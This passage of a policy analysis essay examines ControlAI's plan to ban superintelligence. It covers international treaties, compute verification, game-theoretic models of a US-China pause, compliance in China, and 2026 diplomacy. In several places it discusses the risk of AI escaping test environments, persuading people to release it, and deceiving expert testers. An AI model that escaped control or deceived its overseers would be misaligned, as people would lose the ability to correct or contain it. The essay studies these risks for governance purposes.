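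A related draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, is more specific about institutions. Article III creates an agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. All member states sit in the Conference, which sets policy, controls the budget, elects the Council and considers suspected breaches that the Council reports. The Conference can revise the treaty's annexes on the Council's recommendation, which is a useful check because a majority of states could not quickly relax the rules in the annexes on their own.

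MIRI's agreement is also blunter about enforcement. Members need not enforce the ban against non-members, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to enforce it. These measures can include sanctions and freezing assets. If nothing else works, the agreement acknowledges a right to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

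This makes explicit what Miotti only implies in a warning about war. A government considering building superintelligence outside the coalition would know the risk, and members would have agreed in advance not to obstruct each other. But an agreement among members cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined. The UN Charter forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it takes precedence over other treaties. Without that approval, members would have to argue that destroying a data centre was self-defence, and the target state might respond as it would to any other attack.

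Plan A starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. Six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, published it in July 2026 as part of the AI 2040 project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to slow the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps by about a decade, and to spread power across more companies and countries. GUARD would concentrate the most advanced research in a single institution, whereas under Plan A each country would keep regulating its own companies and the other would check that it did.

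Checking under Plan A is more direct than under ControlAI's plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes American auditors working in Chinese data centres, and Chinese auditors in American ones, to make sure that monitoring technology was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Other auditors in the chip factories would confirm that new chips went to the data centres under inspection. Neither country would have to trust an international agency, and as rivals they would have a strong motive to inspect each other carefully, but also to spy. Other countries would have to rely on the two powers to report honestly on each other.

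Plan A aims for each side to be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are at sites it can audit. In a hypothetical country with ten million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a little over six months if someone gathered them in one place. The auditors would need another way to find a site that large, such as monitoring electricity use.

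If the deal breaks down, Plan A relies on deterrence. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects readers to remember the idea as "mutually assured compute destruction". It is a version of an earlier proposal that states should deter a race by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The threat may restrain two governments with thousands of valuable buildings to lose, but it would do little to restrain a small group that had hidden its chips, because nobody would know where to strike.

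## The third phase and how the restrictions would end

In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would build transformative AI that stays under human control, once the first two phases had stopped the race to superintelligence. Miotti envisions tools that could automate almost any mental or physical work that people chose to hand over. Phase 2 would loosen the restrictions but keep superintelligence off limits.

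Miotti describes how this could work in his Future of Life Institute interview. If scientists knew how much intelligence a system needs to overpower people, governments could set a limit there, apply a safety factor as engineers do, and let developers build anything below it. Until scientists know that, compute thresholds serve as a substitute. The eventual limit could turn out to be much looser than ControlAI's present ones, or stricter.

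### Measuring and predicting intelligence

People could use a metrology of intelligence, or science of measuring it, to determine how capable an existing system is, and a science of intelligence to predict, before anyone trains a system, how capable it will be. Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and thinks people can study it like any other physical phenomenon. Today people can rank a rock, a flower and a mouse by intuition, but they cannot tell whether a chatbot is at the level of a cat or a dog.

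He would start with crude measurements, as early students of temperature did when they put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference. Testers could begin by comparing an AI model with remote workers and recording exactly where the model fails. Most benchmarks only rank models against each other, and developers sometimes train on the questions. A minister who learns that Claude is two points ahead of ChatGPT still doesn't know whether Claude could do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Making the tests harder for AI, as some researchers were doing in 2024, does not fix this.

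*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and sets out a framework for scoring models against that standard. This is close to the metrology Miotti wants, but it scores existing models and does not predict how the next one will score.

His safety factor also needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will fail under 100 tonnes can apply a factor of four and allow 25 tonnes, because weight has a true zero. IQ doesn't, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, and "a quarter of the dangerous IQ" means nothing. Scientists would need to find such a scale for intelligence or express the margin in something else, such as a tenth of the training compute at which they expect danger. As with any compute threshold, better algorithms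 would then shrink the margin by making systems more capable for the same amount of compute.

Suppose that Ostrel, the invented company from the licensing example, plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Its engineers can use smaller runs to forecast how well the model will predict text, but the regulator wants to know whether the finished model could break out of its test environment more than once in a thousand attempts, even with tools that nobody has written yet. Unlike any present method, a mature science would make it possible to predict this from the model's design, training data and compute, with a margin of error, and the prediction would still hold a year after release.

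Docker, the interviewer, doubted that theory usually comes first, because people built steam engines, saw some fail and improved the design before anyone had a grand theory. Miotti agreed that this works when a failure destroys one factory or one aeroplane, since the survivors can learn from it. He said the makers of the atomic bomb, by contrast, worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they could at least calculate the risk because they understood nuclear physics.

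Miotti added that some nuclear explosions had still been larger than expected by "multiple orders of magnitude", which is an exaggeration. In the best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add little to the explosion. A safety factor of three would have covered the error. Nobody can choose such a factor for AI yet, because nobody knows whether forecasts of a model's abilities are typically off by a factor of two or a thousand.

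### Making a system safe by design

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not make a system do what people want. Miotti therefore wants developers to specify formally what an AI must and must not do, and to prove that it complies. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* calls a family of such approaches "guaranteed safe" AI, each with a safety specification, a world model and a verifier.

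For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the specification might require keeping the patient's daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar below one in a million. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar. The verifier would then check a proof that the AI's doses meet the specification if the world model is right. If the model left out the effect of a fever, the patient could die even though the proof was valid.

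This is much harder for a general assistant. Nobody has a formal definition of "do not help anyone build a biological weapon", or a world model that includes everything a user might do with an answer. Miotti concedes that formal proof is costly and slow, but points out that engineers have used it for some of the software in military helicopters and nuclear plants. He suggests starting with core components and explicit assumptions. A developer might prove, for instance, that a system with a fixed amount of compute and no internet access cannot do certain things. This would be useful, though it would prove more about the limits placed on the model than about the model itself.

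Miotti hopes that narrow AI can speed up the work, and mentions AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements. But AlphaProof is a "found system", the plan's term for AI that developers obtain by optimisation, and the plan bars such systems from a major role in improving AIs. If AlphaProof's successor checked every design for a safer model, its role would surely be major. ControlAI could exempt systems that only verify other people's designs, but a developer could then generate thousands of designs automatically and use the verifier to pick the best, so the exemption would have to exclude this kind of search.

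### When the limits would rise, and who would decide

Miotti thinks that governments could set up the institutions and scientists could lay the foundations for safe transformative AI in less than 20 years, if everyone hurried. Miotti agreed with Docker's suggestion that the ban on superintelligence should in principle last as long as the problems take to solve, and that 20 years was a number for people to rally around.

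A Narrow Path gives an aim instead of a date. The line and the safety factor describe what a test would look like, but the plan doesn't specify how accurate the science must be, how many predictions must succeed, or what probability of disaster is acceptable. Two governments could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Phase 2 had succeeded.

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more specific. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, public AI safety institutes would judge how close a system is to escaping human control. A laboratory could go ahead if it showed a regulator that the risk was below, say, 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year, which the post gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

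The figure is less strict than it looks. If 100 such systems each ran at the limit for 20 years, independently of one another, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 3.9%. Most of the world would also survive a reactor accident, which may not be true of a loss of control. A laboratory could not establish the figure by experience, because it would need about 150,000 system-years without a loss of control to be 95% confident. It would have to rely on a theory, which Phase 2 is supposed to produce. Because a precise number is worth little until someone can measure it, ControlAI could have left the number for later and said now what evidence would count.

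The plan is clearer about who makes international decisions. A member of Wood's audience quoted its rules for an Executive Board, modelled on the UN Security Council, which would govern Phase 1. Major states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats and vetoes, and a wider Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. If the Board also decided when to raise the limits, any permanent member could use its veto to keep them forever if they stayed in force by default, or to end them if they expired unless renewed. Keeping the limits by default is much safer, and Miotti's exchange with Docker suggests that he would prefer it.

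The veto would also let one power block a tighter limit, even after better algorithms had made the old one useless. The questioner also worried about compliance, and blamed the veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Whitfield, who had sat on Wood's panel, thought states would agree much sooner to a treaty that kept vetoes. He suggested signing one for Phase 0 and replacing it later with a stronger agreement. Decisions about lifting the restrictions would then probably fall under the second treaty, which has not yet been negotiated.

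Besides safety from rogue systems, it may be worth setting a condition on who controls the AI. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Wood argues that the owners of AI able to do almost all jobs better than people could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain, well before superintelligence. Miotti shares the concern and presents GUARD partly as a commitment to spread the benefits. But a government could pass every technical test for controlling its AI and still use it to dominate everyone else, and the Board would miss this danger if it checked only whether the system was under human control.

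### Whether safety research needs the forbidden systems

A 20-year ban might also prevent the research meant to end it. Some dangerous behaviour, such as deception good enough to fool expert testers, may appear only in very capable models. Researchers limited to weaker models could develop a theory that works on all of them but fails on the first strong one.

This is not much of a problem for the early work. Nobody can explain or bound existing general models, so researchers have years of work on those before they need anything stronger. They can compare models with human workers, try to predict the abilities of small models before training them, and prove properties of narrow systems. But governments would have to let them keep using existing general models for research, and the ban on unbounded systems in ControlAI's brief does not clearly allow this.

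The objection is stronger at the end of Phase 2. Somebody must eventually train a system beyond anything researchers have studied, and the theory will be least tested for that system. GUARD could approach this in small steps under tight security, but security would not remove the danger. Asked by an audience member about secure environments for AI experiments, Wood replied that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks and that some AIs might persuade people to release them or break out. He would forbid certain experiments until it was clear that they would end safely, "if ever".

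Plan A gives researchers more to study than ControlAI's plan does. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would agree in principle to coordinate their AI research, and Larsen told Axios that development would be spread over many years. Scientists could therefore keep examining stronger models as they appeared, but those models would exist before anyone fully understood them. ControlAI would accept slower learning in return for a smaller chance that an experiment causes an irreversible catastrophe. If its view of the danger is right, its approach is better, provided that research on weaker models produces useful results.

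A commenter on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues suggested adding a phase to raise human intelligence. More capable researchers might need less help from powerful AI, but it could take decades to produce them.

### What a delay would cost

Twenty years without superintelligence could mean forgoing large benefits, even if nothing goes wrong. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If some of that progress were in medicine, a safe superintelligence could have saved some of the people who would die during the delay.

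The loss depends on when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. ControlAI's estimate in 2024 was three to 15 years, so a ban lasting until 2044 would forgo between 17 and five years of benefits, not 20. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if

population × reduction in extinction risk > lives saved per year × years lost.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by 17 years would then mean 510 million deaths that it could have prevented. With a world population of 8 billion, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 6.4 percentage points to outweigh those deaths. For a five-year delay, the figure is 1.9 points.

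Miotti believes that superintelligence built now would probably kill everyone, so by this measure he can easily justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject it by the same measure, because no delay can reduce a 1% risk by 1.9 points. Counting future generations would make the case for caution much stronger. But the reduction in risk also depends on Phase 2. If nobody understands AI any better in 2044, the risk will be as high as before, and the delay will have given people between five and 17 more years of life without making the future safer.

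Narrow AI would reduce the loss. The more powerful AlphaFold that Miotti hopes for could help find new drugs without being able to run a company or hack a bank, though it could also help find new pathogens. Drugs must also go through trials in human patients, which a superintelligence might not shorten by much.

Miotti is less convincing when he says that most labour will be automated even without superintelligence, because the plan's limit on general intelligence rules out an AI that outperforms remote workers across ordinary office jobs. Companies could build a separate system for each task, but much office work consists of moving between tasks and noticing when one affects another. Either the limit would hold back much automation, or governments would have to allow systems close to the level that ControlAI considers dangerous.

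### Wood's four choices

Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) sorts the options by how many organisations may legally develop what could become superintelligence:

1. Many may, and governments urge them to be careful.
2. One organisation in the world may.
3. Nobody may take specific steps that could lead to superintelligence until it is clear how to make it safe.
4. Nobody may make any fundamental improvement to AI until it is clear that this would not lead to superintelligence.

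Wood would start with the third choice, and gives the plan's Phase 0 as an example of it. The agreement would say from the start that states might move to the fourth choice if the science of intelligence went badly, or to the second if it went well. This is better than a fixed 20-year ban, because governments would have agreed in advance that evidence could tighten or loosen the limits. Wood's proposal also goes further than ControlAI's plan, since it could eventually let a single organisation build superintelligence.

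Some people would rather have a single, carefully chosen organisation build superintelligence first, because they expect hardware and software to improve until many groups can build it. Wood replies that even a careful team could lose control of it, and that a pause could last longer than they expect because narrow AI could help inspectors keep up with developers, and fewer people would want to build superintelligence as they came to understand the danger. Both are possible, but better monitoring is a hope, and the amount of compute that inspectors must look for keeps shrinking.

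Wood also answers the complaint that restrictions would stifle the tools people need against climate change, cancer and ageing. He says "passive" AI, kept below superintelligence, could supply most of the benefits, and states that gave up some of their own ambitions would receive a guaranteed share. He admits that this promise would be much less believable under the fourth choice, which stops passive AI from improving too. Tightening the restrictions is therefore the weak part of his proposal, because states would have to give up the benefits that had persuaded them to join, just when the science had fallen short of their hopes.

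He does not say what "well" and "badly" mean either. States could settle this by requiring scientists to publish a forecast of what each model will be able to do before its licensed training run, and having independent testers check the forecast afterwards. If forecasts failed at random, 59 correct ones in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 fail. There are too few large training runs to collect 59 quickly, so most of the forecasts would have to be about small models, and success with those might not carry over to large ones. Repeated failures would be easier to interpret. If new models kept turning out to have abilities that nobody had forecast, states would have good reason to tighten the limits, and they would know it long before the 20 years were up.

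## Whether the United States and China would join and comply

ControlAI's treaty depends most on the United States and China because they have most of the computing power and talent needed to build superintelligence. Each must decide whether to stop developing it without being certain that the other has stopped. Game theorists analyze such choices by assigning each outcome a value, or payoff, for each player and checking whether either could do better by changing only its own choice.

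### The payoffs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state values a joint pause at 0. Building superintelligence first and keeping control of it is worth 10, and seeing the rival do so is worth −10. If whoever builds it loses control, both states get −100. If both race, each is equally likely to win. When the risk of losing control is 5%, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

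| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| **United States races** | 4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 4.5, from a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, since 4.5 beats 0 if China pauses and −5 beats −14.5 if China races. China's position is the same, so both race and get −5, though both would prefer the 0 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a joint pause is unstable because either state gains by leaving it.

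If the risk is 20% and nothing else changes, the payoffs become:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| **United States races** | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better to pause too, because it would lose 12 by racing alone. If China races, the United States still prefers to race. The two stable outcomes are a joint pause and a joint race. Both states prefer the joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

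A joint pause is stable when

risk of losing control × cost of losing control > chance of keeping control × value of winning.

With the numbers above, that happens once the risk exceeds about 9%. If both governments were sure that any winner would lose control, racing alone would give −100, and neither would have a reason to leave the pause.

Racing may also make an accident more likely, because hurried developers take less care. If a lone developer has a 20% risk of losing control but two rivals have a risk above 28%, each state should pause even if the other races. A treaty would then be unnecessary, but few governments seem close to believing this.

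### How good verification has to be

In the trust dilemma, a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival is pausing too. If the risk of losing control is 20%, the United States should pause if it is more than 40% sure that China has. If the risk is 10%, it needs to be 90% sure, and if the risk is 50%, only 10% sure. Katzke and Futerman also conclude, without these numbers, that verification can be far from perfect if both states think a race is extremely dangerous. They suggest that if two governments each knew the other was rational, they would need inspections mainly to establish trust at the beginning. That is optimistic, since a defence ministry is unlikely to risk its country's security on a 40% chance that a rival is telling the truth.

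The requirement can be demanding. In their example, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and that China has a 20% chance of developing it if the United States abstains. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will go ahead unless inspectors persuade it that the chance of a Chinese project is below 10%.

Verification can also keep states in a treaty in the prisoner's dilemma, by making cheating worse than complying. At a 5% risk, a state gains 4.5 if it races in secret. If inspectors find the project early enough for the rival to catch up, both states race on equal terms and the cheating state gets −5. A state therefore benefits from cheating only if inspectors have less than about a 47% chance of finding the project in time. At a 1% risk, inspectors would need about a 90% chance to deter cheating. So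 governments that think superintelligence is fairly safe need much better inspections than governments that fear it, and they also have less reason to fund them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a fuller model. Each state either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model also includes one state's lead over the other, the advantage of winning, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. When the states are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than defeat, both race. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the other state races to overtake it. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built also helps, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

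The 15% is a judgement based mainly on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The surveys are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not show that 15% is the right figure. In the simpler model above, a 15% risk would be enough for a trust dilemma, and each state would need to be about 57% sure that the other would cooperate.

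Some governments might prefer to race even if they could fully trust the other side. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, before any risk of disaster is counted, each player gets 2 per round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, because both players prefer the outcome that a treaty would prevent. Over the whole game, joint safety becomes the better outcome only when the maximum accumulated risk exceeds about 13%. That figure depends on the experiment's prizes, but real leaders could be in the same position if they expect great benefits from AI and see little danger. Even perfect verification would not persuade such leaders to sign.

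### ControlAI's argument and the replies

ControlAI thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough that a treaty is in each country's own interest. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. He expects superintelligence to pursue its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until a person decides to use it, so the country that built it first would be overpowered too.

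Miotti also argues that states could check on one another because the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Large data centres also show up in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. He expects such checks to become harder as algorithms and chips improve, perhaps within a few years.

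He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, since people once thought that was unrealistic too and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This supports his case less than it seems to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to keep them from using these weapons. ControlAI's plan needs the strongest states to give up the technology before any of them has it.

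The critics' replies mostly concern what leaders believe. They may doubt the risk, distrust verification or expect to win.

Katzke and Futerman answer the first doubt by starting from a claim made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its developer's army, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. This shows how bad losing control would be, but not how likely it is, and an official who trusts the engineers can agree with all of it and still want to race. The argument still matters because if losing control counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 in the payoffs above, a joint pause becomes stable at a risk of about 1%.

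*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that leaders might discount even a large danger from loss of control because it lies in the future, while defeat by a rival is immediate. It models each state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. In this model, a state that pauses alone always loses, and competition drives safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that destroys both states, so it better describes governments that don't believe in that danger and cannot show that racing is rational for a government that believes in it.

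The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms treaties are rare mainly because inspections risk exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to cover by treaty than AI in general, because a project to build it should look different from civilian AI and no army or industry depends on the result until the project succeeds. Keeping the chips used for training separate from those that run military systems would protect many secrets.

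It is doubtful that work on superintelligence can be separated from commercial AI. The companies most likely to build superintelligence earn their money by selling general-purpose models to millions of customers, and they train the next model with the same staff and often the same kinds of chips. A project that begins as a better office assistant could produce superintelligence without anyone starting a separate programme. Inspectors would then need access to the most valuable companies in both countries, which is the kind of access governments most dislike granting.

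Confidence in winning is harder to overcome. Suppose the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning a race against China. If the risk of losing control were 5%, racing would be worth 0.7 to it, slightly better than a joint pause, so it would refuse even a perfectly verified treaty. If the risk were 20%, racing would be worth −15.2, and it should sign. A leader who expects to win needs stronger evidence of danger than one who expects even odds.

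Katzke and Futerman give two more reasons to doubt that a country would benefit from winning a race to superintelligence. A rival that expected to lose might attack data centres or chip factories before the leading country finished its project, gambling that the war would stay limited. And the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive. Any government should worry about an attack. The threat to democracy is a good reason for voters to oppose a race, but it might not deter a leader who expected to be one of those few people.

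The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed to the investment of more than $53 billion that Alibaba's chief executive had announced on the way to superintelligence. This objection applies to ControlAI's timetable, though not to a joint pause. Pausing alone is the worst outcome in the trust dilemma, and the plan asks each country to legislate at once, on its own. Miotti still wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home while it negotiates.

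Congress could avoid that by passing a law that took effect only once China adopted an equivalent law and opened it to inspection. Katzke and Futerman describe such conditional promises in general terms. The law would show that the United States was serious without requiring it to stop first, though research would continue in the meantime.

Delaying talks could make agreement harder to reach. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which players acted as governments and companies. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, races often ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed to find terms acceptable to both states. Games are limited evidence of how real governments would act, but the result supports starting talks before either side thinks it is close to winning.

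### How the plan might fail in China

The essay on China that grew out of the 2025 red-teaming sprint examines what would happen after Beijing signed the treaty. It criticizes research on AI treaties for tending to treat states as abstract players, and focuses instead on the officials and companies who would have to carry the treaty out.

The plan relies on independent national regulators, and the essayist doubts that China could have one. Central government, local government and industry can pressure Chinese regulators, who tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns when the leadership demands it. A regulator might first overlook some under-reported compute, then a manipulated test, and eventually a company might be working towards superintelligence with official help.

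One of the essayist's examples is Ant Group, a financial technology company whose stock market listing regulators halted in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. This is decent evidence that political priorities can override ordinary procedure, but it also shows that the Chinese state can stop a very powerful company very quickly. For a treaty on superintelligence, that ability may matter more than a regulator's formal independence, as long as the leadership wants the treaty to work.

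The essayist therefore recommends asking China for competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of independence. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects sites alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both Chinese bodies sit within Party-led ministries, yet the arrangement has worked fairly well. It is a useful precedent for inspectors working with officials who are not independent, but a weaker one for finding hidden projects, because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian sites to open to the IAEA.

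Local government is the second weak point. The central government rewards local leaders for growth, investment and prestige, so provincial officials have reasons to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement. The central government changed this by sending its own inspection teams to bypass them. The essayist worries that local officials might similarly protect iFlytek, an AI company in Anhui, and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou.

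The treaty could require central inspection from the start. It could also offer local officials equipment and training, which the essayist admits is a polite way of observing them. China would probably recognise this purpose, but it could accept the offer without admitting that anyone distrusted its provinces. Deeper involvement by the Communist Party might also help. The essayist cites research linking it to more transparent food safety regulation, but is unsure whether this would carry over to AI. More central control would make things worse if the central government itself decided to cheat.

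Even honest regulators might miss hidden chips and split training runs. The essayist cites Pinduoduo, a retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors, as an example of weak internal controls. The case shows that corporate oversight can fail in China, but not that it fails more often there than in the United States, where companies have also had plenty of scandals. The essayist recommends secure chips and records of training runs, and suggests that the Party committees already inside Chinese technology companies could enforce the rules. A committee could order a company to stop very quickly, but it could just as easily order everyone to keep quiet about violations.

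The fourth objection applies equally to the United States. Governments tend to keep a treaty while it suits them. China now has reason to protect its access to foreign markets and technology, but its interests may change once it can make advanced chips on its own. It would then have less to lose by cheating, as the United States already does. If either country supported a secret laboratory, the other would probably do the same. The plan addresses defection by states in Phase 1, but the essayist points out that the treaty would already be in force by then.

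A Narrow Path proposes near-term incentives for countries to join and comply. Countries that stayed out or cheated would face sanctions and trade restrictions. Members would get advanced chips with built-in controls, exclusive use of safety-tested models, prominent roles in GUARD, and a promised share of the wealth if any member developed safe and highly profitable AI.

These offers could change the payoffs. If membership were worth 5 to each state, a joint pause would be stable even at a 5% risk of losing control, because racing alone is worth only 4.5. This works only if a state that races loses the benefits of membership. A state that raced in secret would keep them until inspectors found it, so the treaty would still need verification. A credible promise to share the winnings would also make losing the race less harmful. If losing were worth −2 to each state instead of −10, then at a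 20% risk of losing control, the confidence each needed that its rival would comply would fall from 40% to about 29%. But a state that doubted its rival would honour the treaty would probably doubt this promise too.

The essayist expects a geopolitical impasse to be the largest obstacle to any ambitious treaty, but thinks the United States and the leading AI laboratories may currently be a greater problem than China. American policy in 2026 supports that view. The essayist also argues that assuming China would never comply could itself prevent an agreement.

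### American and Chinese policy in 2026

President Trump describes AI as a contest that the United States must win. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes him as saying in July, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considers such talk worrying because the risks are so extreme. In terms of the payoffs above, Trump puts a high value on winning and gives no sign of expecting the winner to lose control. Miotti concedes that relations with China are tense and that Washington has "minimal appetite" for international cooperation.

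The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

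The American name is misleading to readers of ControlAI's plan, because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including today's chatbots. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House claim that Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text still uses "artificial intelligence". Neither government had committed to discussing a ban on AI that exceeds human ability.

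Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. When Trump agreed to the alerts in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

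Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and wanted to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is close to ControlAI's stated aim, and foreign diplomats can quote it back to Beijing. But Xi did not say that China would stop training any particular kind of model or let inspectors check.

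The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

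None of these measures limits compute. An incident channel lets a government learn that something has gone wrong in the other country, probably after it has happened. Shared testing methods help developers examine models they have already trained. The military understanding restricts what armies do with AI, so both countries could comply with it fully while racing to build superintelligence. An agreement on compute would need a numerical limit, a common way of counting operations, and some right to inspect the other country's data centres.

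The talks could still make such an agreement more likely by changing what each government believes. If Beijing learned that an American model had escaped its developer's control, or Washington learned the same about a Chinese one, both might raise their estimates of the risk. If they used the same tests, each would have less reason to dismiss the other's results as propaganda. This depends on candour, and a government may not want to tell its main rival that it has lost control of a model.

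The United States restricts only China's computing power. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and they do not limit the size of the models American companies can train. They may make Beijing more suspicious of a treaty whose inspectors would rely on a chip supply chain controlled by the United States and its partners.

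The United States could use the same controls to bargain, offering China more chips in return for inspections and a limit that bound both countries, much as the red-teaming essay recommends. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chipmaking, which would make the offer valuable. He also said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. The United States will have less to offer if that effort succeeds.

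## Attempts to get the plan adopted

Only governments can enact *A Narrow Path*, so ControlAI followed it with a lobbying campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). The plan sets out two steps. Campaigners first design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process and ask each person to take a position. Lawmakers come first, but the plan also covers ministers' offices, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups. Any citizen or organisation can follow the plan in their own country without joining ControlAI.

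The campaign asks for a shortened version of the plan. It wants governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, and license advanced AI development. Companies would also have to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities "before they run it". A treaty would follow once enough countries had acted at home and could press the others.

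ControlAI prefers this to working through AI companies or behind closed doors. In its essay on the campaign, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI complains that other plans deal with only parts of the problem, and do so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti, posting as Andrea, adds that a treaty will require money, diplomatic leverage and years of attention from governments. He thinks they will commit these only if they take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, and most politicians have barely heard of it.

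ControlAI also lobbies politicians rather than companies for a practical reason, because if one company agreed to stop, its competitors could carry on, whereas a law would bind them all. The approach assumes that politicians are mostly uninformed rather than unconvinced, and ControlAI's early results in Britain gave some support to this assumption.

### Who has signed, and what they signed

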